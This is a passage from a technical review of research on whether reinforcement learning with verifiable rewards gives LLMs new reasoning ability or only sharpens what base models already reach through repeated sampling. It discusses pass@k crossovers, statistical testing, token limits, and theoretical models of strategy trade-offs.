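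However, these samplers probably do not reach the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran Power-SMC with 64 drafts and found that within 64 tokens about eight of them held nearly all the weight. They then tried a cruder procedure that keeps and copies the four most likely of 16 drafts every 64 tokens. On MATH500 it scored 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC, and the two tied at 76.9% with the instruction-tuned version. So the gains seem to come from best-of-n selection by likelihood, whether or not the sampler reaches the power distribution.

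Talwar and colleagues also trained models toward the power distribution directly, which amortizes the sampling. The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, and 41.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 35.1%. Phi-3.5-mini gained two points on MATH500 but did not improve on GPQA. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short responses. Gentler sharpening, with α = 1.5, raised the instruction-tuned model's pass@k at large k, so a small amount of sharpening need not reduce coverage.

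### When likely answers are wrong

Sharpening by likelihood can only help if likely responses are right more often than unlikely ones, and this is not reliably true. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) finds that, across the questions in a dataset, answers with higher probability are often more likely to be correct. The relationship is much less consistent among responses to a single question, where likelihood is useful mainly if the model is already fairly accurate on the task. Likelihood is also a poor guide for choosing between decoding methods or tuning their settings.

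Sharpening can raise the chance of a correct response and still make the majority vote wrong. Suppose that three different responses, each with probability 0.12, reach the correct answer. One response with probability 0.20 gives a wrong answer, and thousands of very rare responses give other wrong answers. A majority vote over many samples finds the correct answer, which has a total probability of 36% against 20% for the leading wrong answer. Sharpening with α = 3 reduces the probability of the rare responses to almost zero. The correct answer's share rises to 39%, but the leading wrong answer's share rises to 61%, so the vote now selects the wrong answer.

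In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) observed this effect in real models. They tested three models on three benchmarks, taking a majority vote over eight responses. Switching from ordinary samples to power samples with α = 4 lowered accuracy in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 points. The same α also shifts the distribution of responses far more on some problems than on others, because the shift depends on how widely the log-probabilities of a problem's responses vary.

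Likelihood also helped little on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408, so the gain came from solving the same problems more reliably. On the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, power sampling averaged 11.7%, compared with 15.0% for greedy decoding and 23.0% for GRPO. Power sampling also left more responses unfinished or stuck in repetition. Given what Talwar and colleagues found, the sampler may have caused part of this failure, rather than the power distribution itself.

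Zhang and colleagues had the base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but inserted the GRPO model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the GRPO model's 19.3%. Part of the gain came from the opening word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the GRPO model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening but using the base model's own most likely token at the later disagreements raised it only to 14.7%. The base model could write most of each solution itself, but at the later disagreements its top choices added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening word, compared with 5.2 for the GRPO model's.

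## Do trained models solve only what their base models find in many samples?

If training only stores the results of repeated sampling, a base model with enough attempts should solve every problem its trained version solves. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues tested this on public models before and after reinforcement learning. They drew the same number of responses per problem from each model, typically 128, 256 or 1,024, and compared pass@k at every k up to that number.

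Most of the tests were in mathematics. The main base models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Another team had trained them with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The six math benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues also tested models for programming and for math problems with pictures, whose training had started from instruction-tuned models. Each trained model and the model it started from got the same prompt, without worked examples.

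### Base models catch up

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The same happened in programming and in problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

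Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and holding back 821 for testing. This run shows how the gap develops.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems (%) | pass@256, training problems (%) | pass@1, test problems (%) | pass@256, test problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
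| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on the test problems with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. At the end of training, the gain in single-attempt accuracy was still less than a third of what the base model would have gained from 256 attempts and a perfect verifier. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms did about as well as GRPO.

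The base model did not always lead at 256 attempts. On MATH500, which was not used in training, it solved 96.2% of the problems, while the models from all six algorithms solved between 96.4% and 97.4%, a lead of only one to six problems.

Trained models lose coverage partly because their output is less random. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its responses were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

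They also argued that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model, because it gives them low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is per token, and a value of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. This evidence is weak, because a per-token average can be low even when a few crucial steps are improbable. If a 1,000-token solution contains ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each and the rest are certain, its perplexity is only 1.02, but the base model would write it on average once in ten billion attempts.

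### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a model trains on responses written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. They concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning does not.

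The contrast fits the amortization account, since a teacher supplies solutions that the student might never have sampled. But the two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. It still shows, like the results of training for pass@k, that training does not always reduce coverage.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

More attempts also give a model more chances to be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the K responses has both a correct answer and a correct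 chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding only correct answers still promotes correct reasoning.

The stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, can reverse a comparison. Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly 2% of the time, but only 10% of its correct answers come from sound reasoning. The trained model answers correctly 1% of the time, and 90% of its correct answers come from sound reasoning. With 128 attempts, the base model scores higher on ordinary pass@k, 92% to 72%, but the trained model scores higher on CoT-Pass@K, 69% to 23%.

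Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that measures of this kind often show larger gains from training than measures that score only the answer. They also warn that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. On grade-school word problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it got right, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, excluding those that were easy to guess, the base model had a sound solution to five of six and the trained model to four of six. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's coverage on the word problems, but the AIME sample is too small to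 support a conclusion. The crossovers in programming are harder to attribute to luck, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

CoT-Pass@K also bears on the shared-target claim. An answer check accepts both sound and lucky solutions, so filtering the base model's samples with it leaves the ratio of sound to lucky solutions unchanged. If training raises that ratio on a problem, it does something that best-of-n with the same verifier would not. Shared weights could explain this, because sound reasoning is rewarded on many problems and a lucky mistake usually on only one.

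### When is a crossover real?

Both sides of this debate assumed the crossing curves were real. Yang, the statistician whose measurements ruled out a single curve from p to q, asked whether chance could have produced them. The usual error bars can't be used to settle this, because researchers draw them separately at each k but compute the whole curve from one set of responses. If chance puts the trained model below the base model at k = 60, it will probably do so at k = 61 and k = 100 as well. A long stretch where the trained model is below the base model may therefore provide little more evidence than a single point.

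Yang subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's on each problem, so that both models face the same mix of easy and hard problems. The average of these differences, D(k), is positive where the trained model leads. Yang then estimates how far chance could move the curve by multiplying each problem's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number at every k, and repeating this thousands of times. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve in 95% of experiments. Yang accepts a crossover only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

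He applied the test to nine public models on 1,000 problems, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as main examples. The curves for all four visibly crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter model passed, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It was the only one of the nine to pass, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested.

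This does not refute Yue and colleagues, because Yang used a different set of problems and his test often misses real losses of this size. For ProRL-1.5B, another of the nine models, he estimated that 1,000 problems with 256 responses each would reveal the loss 21% of the time, and that an 80% chance would take about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding responses per problem. With the total held at about a million responses, the chance of detecting the loss for DeepScaleR-1.5B under a strict threshold was 88% with 4,000 problems and 49% with 1,000.

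### Token limits

The maximum response length can also create or hide a crossover. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer counts as wrong, and base models often write longer or less focused responses than trained ones. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three length limits. The last column gives the result at the largest k he tested, which was 256 for the middle row and 64 for the others.

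| Token limit | Base responses cut off (%) | Trained responses cut off (%) | Trained model's lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at largest k (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6 | 12.2 | +19.1 | +0.5 |
| 16,000 | 15.5 | 1.9 | +8.3 | −1.1 |
| 32,000 | 5.6 | 0.4 | +7.6 | −1.5 |

The trained and base models' curves don't cross at a limit of 8,000 tokens. They visibly cross at 16,000, but the crossover is statistically supported only at 32,000. More than half of the trained model's single-attempt lead at 8,000 tokens disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish.

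A very short limit can have the opposite effect. In programming, Yang lowered the limit to 2,000 tokens, which cut off half of the base model's responses and 61% to 82% of the trained models'. Both trained models then fell below the base model at every k he tested, although they had been ahead with one attempt under an 8,000-token limit.

Learning to finish within the token limit is useful when that limit applies, but it is a different skill from solving harder problems. In an extreme case, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its responses, and a limit of 32,000 tokens hardly helped. The trained version scored 26 points higher than the base model with one attempt and 38 points higher with 128 attempts.

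### A cleaner test

For his main test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that also appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and set the analysis plan before sampling. Each model wrote 128 responses per problem, each of up to 32,768 tokens. He compared four trained models with their starting models, which had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

At k = 128, the test uses every response, so a problem affects D(k) only if one model solved it at least once and the other never did. The counts in the last two columns therefore determine the difference.

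| Trained model | pass@1, before and after (%) | Difference at k = 128 (points) | Solved only before training | Solved only after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60 → 68 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60 → 72 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74 → 80 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74 → 78 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

Both 1.5-billion-parameter models start ahead of their base models but fall behind as the number of attempts grows, and this crossover is statistically supported. DeepScaleR first falls behind somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts, and ProRL between 12 and 63. Neither 7-billion-parameter model has a statistically supported loss at any number of attempts up to 128, and AceReason stays ahead throughout. Size may not be the reason for this difference, because the four models also differ in their training data and methods. Cut-off responses cannot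 explain the smaller models' losses, since they mostly lowered the base model's scores.

The counts support the mostly-search claim for the two smaller models. Even if DeepScaleR solved its 12 new problems on every attempt, they would account for only 1.1 of the 7.6 points it gained on single attempts. For ProRL, the limit is 1.0 of 11.4 points. So at least 85% of each gain came from problems that the base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts. New problems could account for more of the gain in the larger models, up to 2.1 of 5.3 points for AceReason and 2.0 of 3.7 for Skywork.

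All four trained models solved problems that their base models had missed 128 times in a row. A base model that solves a problem in 0.5% of samples would miss it 128 times in a row about half the time, so these results do not refute the claim that trained models solve only what their base models can find in 1,000 samples.

### Do equally hard problems end up equal?

At its theoretical optimum, training adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every problem. With best-of-n, the new success rate also depends only on the base model's success rate, for a given n. If actual training matched either one, two problems that the base model solves equally often would also be solved equally often by the trained model.

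The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. When Yang divided the trained model's responses into two halves of 64, it had solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and the second problem in neither. An error in the measured base rates can't explain the difference either. Even if the second problem's true base rate were only 5%, the increase in log-odds that took the first problem from 11% to 82% would have taken the second to about 66%.

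To check all the problems at once, Yang split both models' responses into halves, fitted the single curve that best predicted trained success from base success, and measured each problem's deviation from it in each half. If a single curve described the training, the deviations in the two halves would come mainly from separate sampling errors and be nearly uncorrelated. Their correlation was 0.89 for ProRL and above 0.8 for the other three models. Among problems with the same base success rate, ProRL's success rates typically differed from their average by about 16 percentage points. Yang found such variation in all 20 datasets he examined, including programming tests, and almost none when he compared a base model with itself. A single curve with sharp enough bends could produce the same pattern, but for ProRL it would have to be more than twice as steep as the fitted curve at its steepest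 point.

These results show that the trained models' success rates depend on something besides p, so the exact shared target does not describe them. The average effect of training is closer to the ideal. A single curve fitted to DeepScaleR's results has a log-odds slope of 1.24, which suggests that training widens the gap between easy and hard problems. But when Yang let the effect of training vary among problems with the same p, the slope fell to 0.96, with a margin of error that includes the ideal value of 1. For ProRL, the slope fell from 1.81 to 0.84, which means that hard problems gained more in log-odds, on average, than easy ones.

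Uneven results lower pass@k even when average accuracy stays the same. Suppose that training raises the success rate on two problems from 10% each to 50% each. With 16 attempts, the model almost certainly solves both. If training instead takes one problem to 100% and the other to zero, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@16 is only 50% too. Yang estimated what would happen if every problem in a group with the same base rate got the group's average result. Under that estimate, ProRL's crossover disappeared, and DeepScaleR's moved from 23 attempts to 51.

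### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

Yang calls a problem "locked" if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. In the 1,060-problem test, 33 problems (3.1%) were locked for DeepScaleR and 33 for ProRL. Across the crossovers he examined this way, about 2% to 3% of problems were locked.

Removing the locked problems eliminates every crossover, but this follows partly from how they are defined. At the largest k, they are the only problems on which the trained model does worse than the base model, so without them it cannot be behind. Yang therefore also removed the same number of the hardest problems that the base model had solved, regardless of the trained model's results. The curves still crossed for both models, but DeepScaleR's crossover was no longer statistically supported.

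Some problems also look locked by chance. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts, and 16 of them were locked for DeepScaleR and 12 for ProRL. But a problem whose success rate stayed at 1 in 128 would produce no success in another 128 attempts 37% of the time, so about ten of the 27 would look locked even if the model had not changed. A much longer test gives stronger evidence. Yang collected 4,352 attempts on each of 22 problems that had been locked for ProRL at the 16,000-token limit, and 13 of them still had no success.

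More than 99% of the responses to locked problems ended normally with a final answer, and Yang found no correct answers among those the automatic checker had marked wrong. On the 1,060-problem test, a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the responses to a locked problem, compared with 32% for similarly hard problems that had not locked. In half the cases it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

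Giving the trained model the start of a correct solution rarely helped. Yang took nine locked problems for which the base model had written a complete correct solution, gave ProRL beginnings of that solution, and sampled 32 continuations of each. Beginnings of up to 128 tokens never led to a correct answer. With 512 tokens, 2 of 288 continuations were correct, and with 2,048 tokens, 6 of 256. With 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution, 44 of 256 were correct, but five problems still had no correct continuation.

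In one geometry problem, the correct answer depended on an overlap between two corner regions. The trained model's written reasoning identified this overlap but then included a doubt about it, returned to the calculation without it and ended with 89/125 instead of 179/250. The model gave this wrong answer in 125 of 128 responses, and best-of-n with a reliable verifier would have discarded all 125.

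The experiment also partly addresses the objection about lucky guesses. The base model had written valid solutions to these nine problems, so its advantage on them did not come from guessing.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. He trained four with GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems. Three of these used groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, and the fourth used groups of 4 with a KL penalty a tenth as strong. He trained a fifth with supervised fine-tuning on solutions to 1,405 of the same problems.

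He tested them on 3,000 new problems, first with 256 responses per problem. He then drew 4,096 new responses per problem from each model for the 700 hardest. The others were easy enough for every model that they could hardly affect the comparison at such large k.

| Training | First k at which the model trails its base | Difference at k = 4,096 (points) | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
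| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, weaker penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

With a single attempt per problem, GRPO with groups of 8 gained 23 points over the base model, and supervised fine-tuning gained 12. From about k = 200 attempts, all four GRPO models solved fewer problems than the base model. At the largest k, they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, while the supervised fine-tuned model led it by 24.

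The evidence for the GRPO losses is weaker than the matching curves suggest. Only the version with groups of 8 has a crossover that meets Yang's criterion, and at k = 4,096 all four GRPO bands include zero. The four runs also share a base model, training problems and test problems, so they are not independent confirmations. The fine-tuned model's lead is better supported, because its band stays above zero at every k.

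Both methods made answers less varied, GRPO more than fine-tuning. In an earlier test on 1,000 problems, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem in 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model gave 8.6, and the GRPO models gave between 4.0 and 4.4. One problem called for Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds a probability without assuming a particular distribution. The base model gave the correct bound once in 256 attempts and most often used a normal approximation instead. The fine-tuned model gave the correct bound 39 times. None of the four GRPO models gave it, and all of them used the approximation more than 80% of the time.

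The KL penalty did not prevent the narrowing. Making it ten times weaker changed little in Yang's runs, and Yue and colleagues had found a much lower pass@128 with a small penalty than without one.

What we can conclude about the methods from this comparison depends on where the fine-tuning solutions came from. Yang describes them as reference solutions supplied with the problems when explaining the training, but in an appendix describes the same model as the product of rejection sampling. If they were reference solutions, fine-tuning had access to reasoning from outside the base model, and its advantage resembles that of distillation. If the base model had written them, the experiment would directly compare GRPO with the simplest way to amortize best-of-n, and the simpler method would have preserved more coverage.

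Yang also tried to predict the results at 4,096 attempts from the first 256, but the predictions could not even distinguish gains from losses. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 will both usually show no success in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the model solves the first 98% of the time and the second only 4% of the time, so claims about what a base model can do with thousands of samples need to be tested with that many.

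### From small open models to frontier systems

The tests cover models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Yang's clearest crossovers are in the smallest. His own GRPO runs had 17 to 30 times fewer updates than DeepScaleR or ProRL. Longer training could make the losses worse, as it did in the run by Yue and colleagues, or it could give the model time to combine skills it rarely combined before. Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model.

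Nearly all the evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent that uses tools gets new information at every step, and small improvements per step compound over a long task. Yue and colleagues suggested that training with many rounds of interaction might produce abilities their tests did not find, and Yang lists such settings as an open question.

A direct test on a frontier system would need the model from immediately before and immediately after reinforcement learning. Comparing the finished product with an early base model would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers also train on supervised data, including solutions from other models, and that data can expand coverage by itself. The test would also take a lot of compute. Yang's deep sampling took about 2.9 million responses per model on the 700 hardest problems alone, and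 these were short responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

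## Why does training gain and lose problems when best-of-n would do neither?

Best-of-n handles each problem separately, so searching on one has no effect on the others, and it never lowers the chance of solving a problem. Training changes weights that the model uses for every problem, so a training step that helps with one problem can make another harder. The same step can also help with a problem for which no correct answer has been sampled yet.

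### Strategies that all problems share

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models the losses mathematically. A policy chooses among several solution strategies and picks strategy j with probability w_j, whatever the problem. Strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, so the policy solves x with probability

p_x = sum over j of w_j q_xj.

Training changes only the strategy weights w_j. It multiplies each weight by e^(τ f_j) and rescales them to sum to 1, where f_j is strategy j's average success rate over all problems and τ grows as training continues. This is an exponential tilt like the one for a single prompt, except that a strategy that does well on average gains weight even on problems where it always fails.

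In the earlier example, the model has two methods, one that solves 60% of problems and another that solves the rest. When the model uses them in those proportions, its pass@1 is 52% and its pass@16 is above 99.9%. Training favors the first method because its average success rate is higher. Once the model uses that method 99% of the time, pass@1 has risen to 59.8%, but the success rate on problems that need the second method has dropped from 40% to 1%, and pass@16 has dropped to 66%.

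Liu asks when a change in the w_j can be a "free lunch", meaning that it raises the success rate on some problem and lowers it on none. According to the theorem, no free lunch exists if and only if one can give every problem a positive price so that all strategies earn the same total:

sum over x of (price of x) × q_xj = the same value for every j.

In the example, suppose each problem in the larger group is worth 2 points and each problem in the smaller group is worth 3. Both methods then total 120 points per hundred problems. Shifting weight between the methods cannot change the policy's total, so a gain on one problem requires a loss on another.

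Such prices exist whenever each strategy is the only route to some of the problems. Any change in the w_j, including one that raises pass@1, then takes weight from at least one strategy and makes the problems that only it solves harder. The result still holds if the other strategies have a small chance of solving those problems. With ten strategies that each succeed at least half the time on their own problems, it holds for success rates of up to just under 2.8% by the others.

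It is not enough for each strategy to be the best at something. Liu gives a counterexample with these success rates:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A policy that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time solves the three problems with probabilities of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.50. Switching entirely to C gives 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00, an average gain of 17 percentage points with no loss on any problem.

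Liu also proves that if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, no problem's success rate would ever fall. Best-of-n loses nothing for the same reason, because it treats each problem separately.

Liu, the sole author of this preprint, trained no language model and claims more in the abstract than the theorems support. According to the title, every gain in pass@1 loses some pass@k. The theorem guarantees only that some problem gets harder. The base model is certain to overtake the trained one at large k only if the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, and Liu constructs cases where this condition fails and no crossover occurs. Liu also writes in the abstract that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", which is close to an assumption of Liu's model. The q_xj are fixed, so training cannot improve how well the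 policy carries out a strategy, and the w_j are the same for every problem, so the policy cannot learn which strategy suits which problem. A policy that learned to tell the two groups in the example apart would solve every problem there on the first attempt.

The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has a list of a real model's strategies. When published curves for one model showed no crossover on MATH500 up to 256 samples, Liu concluded that the crossover, if there is one, happens at more than 256 samples.

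### Correct answers that training rarely samples

Liu's lemma assumes exact gradients, but training estimates them from only a few rollouts per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the lost problems to this limited sampling combined with weights shared across problems. In Zhou's two-mode account, the base model follows a correct approach to a problem with probability w and a wrong one otherwise. A group of eight rollouts misses the correct approach 43% of the time at w = 0.10, 92% at w = 0.01 and 98% at w = 0.002. When all eight fail, the problem provides no learning signal for GRPO, but updates from easier problems still make the model's choices less varied, so the rare correct approach may disappear before any group contains it.

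Zhou simplifies the outcome to a threshold on w, above which the model commits to the correct approach and always succeeds, and below which it commits to the wrong one and always fails. If a problem has w = 0.01 and that is below the threshold, its pass@256 drops from 92% to zero. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective would have raised w on every problem where it was above zero, so in this account the losses come from limited sampling, not from the objective.

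To test the idea, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems with a safeguard called per-problem base anchoring. The frozen base model attempts each problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, GRPO proceeds as usual. If it never succeeds, a penalty for drifting from the base model replaces the GRPO update on that problem. The averages over three training runs on the Omni-MATH test set were:

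| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0 | 73.0 |

Anchoring improved both measures in all three runs, but the loss it was designed to prevent was under one point, about as large as the variation between runs. In a single run, leaving the anchored problems out of training gave nearly half of the benefit. Zhou also counts lost problems, but reports 654 among those the base model rarely solves and only 201 among all problems, so the counts either cover different test sets or conflict.

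*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested whether a trained model still occasionally solves problems it seems to have lost. The study compared two stages of one training run on 150 problems, with 320 samples per problem. At step 50 the model solved 33 problems that it no longer solved at step 275, and it had gained none. The researchers then drew up to 2,048 new samples for each of the 33 and found no correct answer, while 33 comparable problems that the model had kept all yielded one within 64 samples. These failures put the average success rate on the lost problems below about 1 in 22,000, so for practical purposes the model could no longer solve them.

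### Updates on problems already solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a different explanation, that most training updates go to problems where pass@k is already near its maximum. If one of eight rollouts solves a problem, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about 1 in 700 trillion, so further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it can make the model's answers less varied.

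The estimate of 1/8 may be far too high. A problem with a true success rate of 0.005 produces at least one success in 4% of groups of eight, yet its pass@256 is only 72%. The researchers allow for this elsewhere by averaging over the possible rates. With that averaging, a small rise in the success rate adds about 32 times as much to the expected pass@256 when none of the eight samples succeeded as when one did.

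They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the full run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

The researchers then updated the model only on problems with no observed success. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. They conclude that training can expand the set of problems a model solves, but that updates on solved problems hide the expansion.

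This experiment changes both the choice of problems and the direction of the updates. When all eight rollouts fail, every update makes a sampled answer less likely, and when all eight succeed, every update makes one more likely. Zhu and colleagues had already found that learning only from wrong answers preserves pass@256, while learning only from correct ones reduces it. The direction of the updates could therefore explain part of the pattern that the researchers attribute to the choice of problems. Eight rollouts are also a poor test of whether a problem is unsolved, because all eight fail 87% of the time on a problem with a pass@256 of 99%.

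Their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much a higher success rate is expected to raise pass@16. Unlike the pass@k objectives discussed earlier, it gives the most weight to groups with no successes, and it skips problems with four or more successes. BBG builds on Zhu and colleagues' method of giving correct answers less weight, and the table compares the two.

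| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 (%) | OlympiadBench pass@256 (%) | Minerva pass@1 (%) | Minerva pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Less weight on correct answers, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| The same, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

BBG preserved the base model's coverage on these benchmarks but did not extend it, although on AIME 2025 it solved three more of the 30 problems than the base model did within 256 attempts. Stopping training early achieved much of the same effect without a new method. All these results come from one training run per method.

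Zhou shields problems that had no success in eight attempts, while the overtraining experiment trains only on those problems. Both methods reportedly raise pass@256, so the success of either one does not establish which updates cause the losses.

### Better steps instead of more attempts

Shared weights also allow gains that best-of-n could not produce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, start from what they call the multiplicative barrier. If a solution needs M steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability s, it solves the whole problem with probability s^M. For 100 steps, this gives:

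| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole problem | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | about 113,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | about 505 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 7 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 2 |

Best-of-two with a check after every step would raise the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99. A model trained to match that rate would solve the whole problem 37% of the time. Best-of-n on complete solutions would need about 17,000 attempts to do as well. So training can amortize a small amount of search on each step and reach a much higher success rate than the same amount of search on complete solutions would.

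Wang and colleagues tested the idea on puzzles based on four artificial algebraic systems, including simplified versions of an Enigma machine and a Rubik's cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems that required two to five operations. Of the test problems that a base model had failed 128 times in a row, training made 22.6% solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

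The training never included a multi-step problem, so it cannot have stored the results of searching for multi-step solutions. But the base model may still have been able to solve such problems. A run of 128 failures is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, which the researchers use as their cutoff for inability. In their example, five steps that each succeed with probability 0.3 give an overall success rate of 0.24%, and a thousand samples would include a correct solution 91% of the time. Some of the gain may also come from learning the required answer format, since the models earned almost no reward at the start of training even on single operations.

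In the same runs, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly kept those skills. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards the average over all problems and so allows a model to get worse at one skill while improving at another.

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning expands what language models can solve outside artificial tasks comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models for unusually long. *BroRL* (2025), a follow-up that instead increases the number of rollouts per prompt, credits ProRL with demonstrating that prolonged training produces this expansion. According to Liu, ProRL's argument is that long training keeps the trained model ahead of its base model.

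Later tests of ProRL's released models give this claim little support. Of the statistician Yang's competition problems, ProRL-1.5B lost more than it gained. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), by Shan Yang, a different researcher, tested a second version on physics problems at the 8,000-token limit used in its training. The whole improvement came from finishing answers within the limit. Neither test rules out expansion on other kinds of problem.

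### Impossible or only rare?

A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that a problem "unsolved in 256 samples" may have a success rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a model would fail all 256 attempts 97% of the time. It would fail all 4,096 attempts, the number per problem in the statistician Yang's controlled test, 66% of the time.

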